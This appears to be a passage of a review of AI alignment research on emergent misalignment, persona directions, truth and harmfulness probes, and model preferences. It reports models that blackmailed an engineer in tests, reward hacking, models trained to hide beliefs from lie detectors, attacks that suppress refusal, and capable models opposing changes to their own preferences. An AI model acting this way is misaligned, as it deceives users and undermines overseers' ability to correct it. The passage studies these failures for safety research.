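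The third control does not always work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated it with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose, but this difference had disappeared from its behaviour by the end of training.

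Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so it can't be a side effect of the training that turns a model into a polite assistant. The effect doesn't require training on code either. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. These sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, whereas the numbers in subliminal learning have no recognisable connection to the trait. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers mainly when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

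Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than glaring ones. Using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

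### A persona that the model already had

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others (2025) found that copies of a model fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions for misalignment in their activations. Removing the direction found in one copy reduced misbehaviour in others. This does not always work. In the Olmo model described earlier, removing a direction found in another copy made things worse.

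To find the concept behind such a direction, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with the top 1,000. They called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) shows the passages that activate it most, which include quotations from a Nazi war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers. Subtracting it almost eliminated them in the model trained on insecure code, but only reduced them in the one trained on bad legal advice.

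This supports step 2 of the argument, that fine-tuning attaches behaviour to concepts a model already has. A malicious character would give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the training data. The model then takes on the character's other traits too.

Fine-tuning changes more than one persona, though. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm and satire, and these were more active after training on obviously wrong advice than after training on subtly wrong advice. Models trained on the obvious errors also gave more absurd answers. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken during the same training, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour.

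Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before any fine-tuning. He gave the original Qwen model the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. These differences overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects (0.51, compared with 0.0008 by chance). When Nadaf removed them throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

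However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The result shows that this model used the persona to learn that behaviour, but not that anyone could remove the broad part of what it learned and keep the narrow part.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of a model that produce the shared direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, each on bad advice about a different subject. They then ranked 368 *attention heads*, the units of a model's attention mechanism, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. The same three heads were among the top five in every copy. The table shows what happened when the researchers replaced the outputs of five heads with those from the original model.

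| Bad advice about | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Putting the heads' outputs from one copy into another restored 59–119% of their original effect on which answer the model preferred. The test used only nine questions, and all three copies started from the same model. The result is good evidence that different bad lessons use the same existing parts of one model, but not that different models share a circuit.

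Fine-tuning on harmful data in one language can also cause misalignment in others. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning Tiny Aya models on harmful English data. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages tested, including Turkish, Hindi, Hausa and Yoruba. These models have only 3.35 billion parameters, so a model evidently doesn't have to be large for misalignment to spread this widely. Misalignment was stronger in languages whose representations overlapped more with a shared misalignment direction, much as training against toxic text carried over best to languages the model represented similarly to English.

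### Why the general lesson may be easier to learn

A model can learn to give bad medical advice and nothing worse. Soligo, Turner and others showed this by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the same training data produced general misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they compared the two solutions on two measures:

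- *Efficiency* is how well a solution fits the training data for a given amount of change to the model. If Δ is the change to the parameters θ, the more efficient solution has the lower training loss L(θ + Δ) when both have the same length ‖Δ‖.
- *Stability* is how well the fit survives disturbance. If ε is a random change of fixed size, the more stable solution has the smaller rise in loss, L(θ + Δ + ε) − L(θ + Δ).

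The general solution did better on both. It consistently reached a lower loss even on the narrow data, according to the review of this work in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*.

In an invented example, a change of length 1 towards general misalignment lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, while the narrow solution needs a change of length 2 to lower it as much. Training moves a model in small steps, so it will usually reach the general solution first. An extra condition ("but only about medicine") makes a rule harder to learn, as in the earlier example measured in bits.

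Nadaf's measurements rule out one simple version of this explanation, in which the original model could become malicious without disturbing anything it had already learned. If that were so, the loss would be flat in the malicious direction, but it curved about seven times as steeply there as in random directions. This is consistent with the finding on stability, which concerns the loss on the bad examples *after* fine-tuning.

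### Whether larger models learn broader lessons

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 20%, while weaker recent OpenAI models gave almost none. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reviewed the earlier comparisons and made a larger one. They took GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure copy scored than the secure copy in each of two training runs.

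| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

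Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both runs. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67 for training on code. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers trained the open models on reckless medical advice instead. The correlation for code depends mainly on the few models above 200 billion parameters. Two of those are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

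Results for smaller models are mixed. Turner, Soligo and others (2025) tested chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that misalignment increased with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. Dickson and others (2025) found a slight but not statistically significant decrease in misalignment with size between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

Model family explains some of this. Gemma is an exception, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's data the smaller of two GPT-OSS models became slightly better behaved than its secure copy. But family can't explain all of it, because the effect also grows with model size within the Qwen3 and Llama families.

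The judging method affects the level more than the trend. Betley and colleagues count answers below a threshold, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein average a score, and two AI judges agreed only moderately on their completions. Comparing rates across studies is therefore unwise, but a study that uses the same judge for all its models can still show a trend.

Small models may produce more garbled answers, and most studies exclude or re-sample these, which could hide misalignment. But Haseeb and Tahir's models had only 3 billion parameters, and at least three-quarters of their answers in the main test were coherent. On a wider set of unrelated questions, 27–35% of the models' answers were both coherent and misaligned.

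The choice of training data seems to matter more than any of these. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's review, Chua and others (2025) found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves found that training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 open models. So if there is a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, it applies to insecure code but not to all harmful training data. A plausible reason is that dangerous medical advice is plainly harmful, while a model has to understand security quite well to recognize that a file permission is unsafe.

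Betley and colleagues also found that requiring answers in the form of Python code increased misalignment in every model trained on insecure code, including those that had seemed unaffected. The weaker models may have learned a similar lesson but tied it more closely to code. That would support step 3, although answers written as code are also closer to the training data and harder to judge.

A larger model might also misbehave more widely simply because it learned the training behaviour more thoroughly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, separated these possibilities in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured unsafe answers in the subject of the training data (rate p) and in another subject (rate q), and found that the two followed a line:

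Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would give unsafe answers about home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the home repair rate would be 50%, and if the medical rate were 98%, the home repair rate would be about 70%.

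Surprisingly, models of different sizes and families fell on roughly the same line for each pair of subjects. Once two models had learned the trained behavior equally well, size made little difference to how far it spread. The fit was imperfect. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's rates from a line fitted to the other models, the line explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. All five models are also far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects, and the correlation with size that Schreiber and Goldstein report doesn't adjust for how well each model had learned the task.

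A related effect grows more steadily with model size. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models trained repeatedly on their own answers to harmful requests, produced with the added cue "Excellent". The increase in compliance grew with every step in size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, reaching about 65 percentage points in the largest model. The smaller models complied more to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. The training also used harmful requests from the start, so the result is better evidence of how strongly larger models respond to cues than of how broadly they generalise.

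### Breadth that comes from the test

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual tests count too many answers as emergent misalignment. It distinguishes levels of generalisation and excludes answers that a narrower lesson would explain. For example, if a model trained on bad medical advice tells a bored user to try expired pills, it is still giving bad medical advice, so that answer is excluded. The measured rate also depends on the questions. GPT-4o's rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

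Askin and colleagues tested how far misalignment spreads across subjects and tasks. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), and fine-tuned models on bad examples from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring in one subject also tutored badly in the others. Between tasks, misalignment spread strongly between advising and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling a user what to do.

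Some of that pattern arises because a summary of a mathematical passage leaves little room for a harmful answer that still makes sense. The pattern also suggests that many models learn something like "mislead the person asking", which extends beyond medicine but is narrower than evil. So the effect is smaller once we allow for the objection, but it remains. Wang and colleagues found broad misbehaviour even though they did not count a mere desire for power as misalignment.

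### When developers want the lesson to spread

Anthropic had the opposite problem with the Claude models that sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a test. Training on cases like the test did not improve results in separate audits, but training on ethical advice to users did. Kutasov and colleagues needed about 3 million tokens of such advice to match the effect of roughly 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The result depended on the quality of the reasoning. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

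Training on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike the effect of the documents in OpenAI's experiment on training partway through development. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat examples also made the model behave better in tests that involved tools, although the tools were of no use for the training requests.

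In one scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have been partly tied to a character called Claude rather than to AI assistants in general.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the most obvious dataset gave the narrowest result and the researchers had to try many others. Their success shows that training can teach broad lessons, though Lindsey's statement suggests that it still doesn't do so routinely.

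Fine-tuning on 6,000 flawed programs can corrupt a model's character, while thousands of good examples barely improve it. Good examples can generalise just as easily, though, when the model has a familiar character to return to. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and the same number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues likewise restored good behaviour with examples from almost any of their 12 combinations. Villains and helpful assistants are both well-established characters. But the model's training data may show how an AI should act when it can secretly protect itself from shutdown mainly through science fiction, so a few examples of restraint could easily teach it a rule that applies only to those examples.

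### Wording that keeps a lesson in its place

The control with educational code shows that a sentence of context can change what a model learns. *Inoculation prompting* deliberately adds such context to the training examples, in the form of an instruction to behave badly. The model can then match the examples by following the instruction, with less need for its general character to change. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Tan and others (2025) used this method to reduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but suitable prompts could bring much of it back.

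Behaviour trained in one context sometimes spreads to others. OpenAI once rewarded a model for metaphors about creatures when it was playing a "nerdy" persona, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. To explain this case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default persona, which influences all the others. In their account, if the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default and the behaviour spreads. If the prompt evokes a very different persona, only that persona changes.

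To test this, they fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on four behaviours under 15 different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). One of the behaviours was mentioning goblins. They defined the narrowness of a lesson as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under the training prompt and 30% under other prompts, the narrowness is 60 points. Prompts that moved the model's average activations further from their default before training tended to produce narrower behaviour, with a correlation of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger. "You are a helpful assistant" was among the prompts that let the behaviour spread widely.

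An intervention supports the explanation. A model was first trained to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then trained to flatter users under that prompt. The first stage reduced the narrowness from 26 points to 5.6. For *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, it reduced the narrowness from 18.5 points to about zero.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to limit directly how far training generalizes, by penalizing changes in the model's behavior under a reference persona. Soligo, Turner and others used a similar penalty to produce narrow misalignment. In reinforcement learning on a task with exploitable scoring, Zhao and colleagues' penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

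Other methods change which layers of a model are trained, or for how long. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing ordinary settings, such as the learning rate, mostly moved models along the same line, so less spread also meant less learning. Training only the last three layers did better, with a slope β of 0.37 for medical advice and home repairs, compared with 0.63 for the first three layers. This limited the spread of unsafe advice, but flattery spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained.

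Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In five of the seven training runs on code that produced misalignment, they could stop before it appeared but after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. They could not do this in any run on medical advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* is less encouraging, even about a single dataset. It compared 29 training schedules for one model and found none that gave better general behaviour with a similar or lower training loss. The two results may be compatible, because a model can write insecure code reliably while its training loss is still falling. If so, stopping early prevents broad misalignment by leaving the data slightly underfitted, which is acceptable only when the task is easy to learn.

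## Are the abstract directions for truth, harm and value the intended ones?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a lesson that applies as broadly as intended but is about the wrong concept. An honest assistant needs some concept of truth, a safe one needs some concept of harm, and one that acts on its own also needs a way to rank outcomes. Researchers have looked for all three inside language models, and their results help show whether models have the intended concept or something that usually accompanies it.

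### A truth direction that became clearer with size

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used fixed templates to build sets of simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. In the false statements about cities, they chose the countries so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They made other sets by, for example, adding "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller", so that surface cues that went with true statements in the original sets went with false ones in the new sets.

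Negated statements also help to separate truth from likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model's most probable country was France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it was 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones.

The smallest model grouped number comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true comparisons from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the largest model, the same direction separated true from false for both. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger" and "smaller" comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements. This supports step 1 of the four-step argument, though the evidence comes from only three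 model sizes in one family.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects a model's output. They added it to the activations on false Spanish statements and scored the result so that 1 means the model labeled them true as confidently as it labels true ones. In the largest model, a direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.81, but a direction from likely and unlikely text with no facts in it still scored 0.68. Truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95), so this test couldn't separate them well. The reverse test, making true statements seem false, separated them better, with scores of 0.95 for the first direction and 0.27 for the second. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely text also did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likelihood and truth differ.

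### Why negation can reverse a probe

Earlier in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* had shown that truth probes can fail badly on negated statements. Their probes for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model were right about 81–83% of scientific statements but only 37–41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%.

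Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, re-examined. It says that a model has one direction for truth in general, g, and another, q, that reverses when a sentence is negated. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation vector is then roughly

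x ≈ m + t g + t p q,

where m is a constant. The difference between the averages for true and false statements is 2(g + q) for plain statements and 2(g − q) for negated ones. How well a probe built from the first difference works on negated statements therefore depends on

(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖².

The probe works if g is longer than q, performs at chance if they are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if q is longer. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels q, which would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better when trained this way.

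Poulis and colleagues found all three cases inside one Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%, and a probe trained on plain statements labeled almost all negated statements incorrectly. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions explained about 33% each. In the middle layers, g explained more than q, and the probe classified negated statements correctly. A smaller model might therefore seem to lack a general concept of truth because researchers looked at too early a layer.

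### Rivals that negation leaves in place

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties other than truth that a successful truth probe might have found, including "true and easily verified online", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Labelled data can't easily rule them all out, because people can only label statements when they are sure whether they are true.

Requiring consistency doesn't solve the problem either. One method uses no labels, and instead searches for a property whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. But if B means "commonly believed", then for any statement x,

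Pr(x and B) + Pr(not x, or not B) = 1,

so "true and commonly believed" can pass the same kind of check. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, it was right only 50–57% of the time, often because the probe had simply learned which sentences contained a negation.

A dataset can separate the main rivals if it includes statements on which they disagree:

| Statement | True | Likely text | Commonly believed | What the user expects |
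|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | no | no |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in France (after the user asks the model to play a liar). | yes | no | yes | no |

No two columns are the same, so a probe's outputs on statements like these would show which property it follows. Marks and Tegmark's datasets cover the first two rows, and they acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from common belief. The third row is like the common misconceptions on which Wen and colleagues' models kept switching rules.

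The way models learn about truth may also produce such rivals. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to occur alongside other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and later formed a direction that separated true from false, because a text's accuracy so far helps predict what comes next. If large models learn about truth in the same way, the direction may also group mistakes that otherwise accurate writers share with true statements.

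### Recent tests of truth probes

Two papers from June 2025 seem to disagree about how widely truth probes work. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that probes generally failed on new kinds of task, although they carried over between tests of factual recall. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on simple facts did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself. The papers may disagree partly because they measured different things. Poulis and colleagues distinguish probes that test whether a given statement is true from probes that test whether a model's own answer is correct, and place the first paper's probes in the latter group.

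They also found that truth directions are reliable mainly for facts a model can recall. The directions became less reliable when the model had to work something out, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. This is a problem for a goal based on truth, because many of the claims that matter most have never been written down.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested the last column of the table, mainly using Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on *sycophantic lying*, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random honest answer above a random dishonest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

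The probes did equally poorly when the user asked the model to play a dishonest person. In that dataset, the user expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the *true* ones as lies. A probe for literal truth should score near 0, and a probe for what the user expects should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they didn't cleanly track either literal truth or the user's expectations.

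A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the model has directions that cover all these cases. But the researchers needed examples of each kind of lie to find these directions. The model also may not act on such a direction. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pushing along the general direction made the model slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while pushing along most of the narrower directions made it slightly better.

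Chat training affected ordinary truth probes' scores on sycophantic lying more than model size did. The probes scored 0.74 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models before chat training, and 0.59 and 0.62 respectively afterward.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the widest comparison of model sizes. It tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

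Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. One set, for example, treated the user as a woman when translating into French but denied knowing the user's gender. The accuracy of the three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Badly set thresholds explain part of the drop, since a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold fell less, from 0.87–0.93 to 0.62–0.75. The fourth detector, a language model that read the trained models' written reasoning, still reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. All 13 models were based on two similar 27-billion-parameter models, so nobody yet knows whether detecting trained lies gets easier with size.

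### Recognising harm and refusing

The refusal direction governs whether a model declines a request, which may differ from whether it judges the request harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a separate direction for harmfulness. They compared activations at the last word of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. The most useful cases were harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. For these requests, activations at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse, while those at the last word of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful.

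To test the two directions, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because "No" also resembles the start of a refusal, so the push might have produced that word whatever the model judged.

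These experiments also help to separate harm from "sounds illicit". If the harmfulness direction tracked how a request sounds, it should misclassify harmless requests that sound bad and harmful requests in respectable language. Zhao and colleagues report that a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a detector based on the model's internal representation of harm. In a Qwen2 model, it caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, while Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe requests, caught 17.8%. The direction therefore seems closer to harm than to illicit wording, although the detector still missed a quarter of the disguised requests.

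*HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on whether it internally represented them as harmful. Some attacks also work by suppressing refusal while leaving that representation in place. A model can therefore have the intended concept while its behaviour depends on something else. Developers could use the concept to detect harmful requests even after refusal has failed, and *HARC* describes training that links the two directions.

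*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), by Reblitz-Richardson, examines what refusal does depend on. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, the directions that represent moral content were almost complete by the end of pretraining. But the refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model.

Reblitz-Richardson then copied moral information between 42 pairs of matched requests, starting with one direction and gradually adding more. The model's moral judgements changed more with each addition, but its refusals responded to a single harm direction and hardly to the others. About three-quarters of what determined refusal lay outside the moral directions. This could include legitimate information about the request, or cues such as its wording. Step 2 of the argument is therefore only partly right for this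 model, because training connected refusal to an existing concept of harm but also to much else. The result may not generalize, since refusal in a Llama model seemed to depend on broader moral content.

None of these studies establishes how the link between harm and refusal changes with model size. The models in Reblitz-Richardson's comparison had 7 to 20 billion parameters and came from different developers.

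### Preferences that become more consistent and more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. There were 500 outcomes in all. The researchers gave each pair in both orders and then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

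P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

A model's preferences are coherent if a single set of utilities predicts choices that weren't used to fit them. The fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by MMLU scores. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Probes also predicted utilities from activations more accurately in larger models.

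More capable models' utilities were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to overlapping pretraining data. This is the closest parallel, for values, to Huh and colleagues' convergence claim, and it is not reassuring about step 4. More capable models were more opposed to having their preferences changed in future, while a developer who may need to correct them would want the opposite. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by force.

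The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Most people would reject both preferences. But these figures describe only one model, and the method can turn a mild preference into a large ratio. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives as a ln N + b. Suppose that a is 0.2 for both countries and the variances of the two utilities add up to 1. A ratio of ten to one then needs a difference in b of only 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46. With that difference, the model would choose the favoured country 68% of the time when equal numbers of lives are at stake.

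### Objections and replications

The order of the options can also distort the results. If a model picks option A 90% of the time regardless of which outcome is listed as A, it will appear to choose each outcome half the time when the two orders are averaged. It will then look indifferent, even if it has a weak preference. If more capable models are less affected by order, their preferences will appear stronger and more coherent than those of weaker models for that reason alone.

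Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026) addressed this by estimating the effect of order separately, and found it was large in several of their 20 models. They also required each model to begin the task it had chosen, so its choice had a consequence. After they removed the effect of order, preferences were still stronger in more capable models, and cycles were again rarer.

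The 20 models had broadly similar preferences about which questions to answer, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models. Agreement on work tasks was lower, at about 0.5 to 0.6, and tended to be between models of similar ability. This looks more like preferences that vary with ability than convergence on one set of values.

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. This shared preference seems clearly unintended, because a developer who wanted a helpful and honest assistant would want it to answer these questions. Training on human approval is a plausible cause, since people may give lower ratings to answers they don't want to hear.

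Even when a model's choices are coherent, they may be of little use for predicting what it will do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven models and predicted 94% of new choices correctly, but reported a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

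Coherence is also a weak requirement, since a model could consistently prefer worse outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a stricter test that varies Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes along a scale from least to most desirable, so researchers know the correct order in advance and can check whether a model's utilities follow it.

### What a decisive test would need

Ordinary test scores can hide whether a model follows the intended concept or a similar one. Suppose that "harmful" and "sounds illicit" give different labels to 2% of requests. A model that follows "harmful" scores 100%, and one that follows "sounds illicit" scores 98%, which looks like the same concept with a little noise. The informative score counts only the requests where the labels differ. The first model scores 100% on these and the second scores zero. A hundred such requests are enough to measure this score to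 within about ten percentage points.

The people who label these cases must be able to tell the concepts apart:

| Intended concept | Rival | Disputed case | Who could label it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Common belief | A result that surprises most people | Specialists in the field |
| Truth | What the user expects | A confident expert who is wrong | Someone who checks the answer without knowing the user's view |
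| Harm | Sounds illicit | A poisoner's question in dry technical language | A toxicologist |
| Value | What raters approve | A plan with a drawback that the raters couldn't see | People who know about the drawback |

The last row is the hardest, because informed people often disagree about values. Mazeika and colleagues took the preferences of a citizens' assembly as their target, but they simulated its members from census profiles. A proper test would need real people and should report how much they disagree.

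Researchers would fine-tune models of several sizes, all with the same design and pretraining data, only on cases where the intended concept and its rival agree. They would then measure the share of disputed cases in which each model follows the intended concept. They would do this once with a probe and once from the model's behaviour, since Zhao and colleagues' results show that the two can differ. If scale makes models more likely to use the intended concept, the share should rise towards 100% in larger models. If scale only makes concepts more abstract, larger models should stop making mistakes about negation or unfamiliar languages, but the share should stay the same. Baines and colleagues' experiment with ships' crews had roughly this design, but it used an invented rule.

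In Friedl and colleagues' example, the bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice, so nobody can label them. Researchers could imitate this by planting bugs themselves and training a model on labels from engineers who don't know where the bugs are. They could then check whether the model reports the planted bugs or predicts what those engineers would say.
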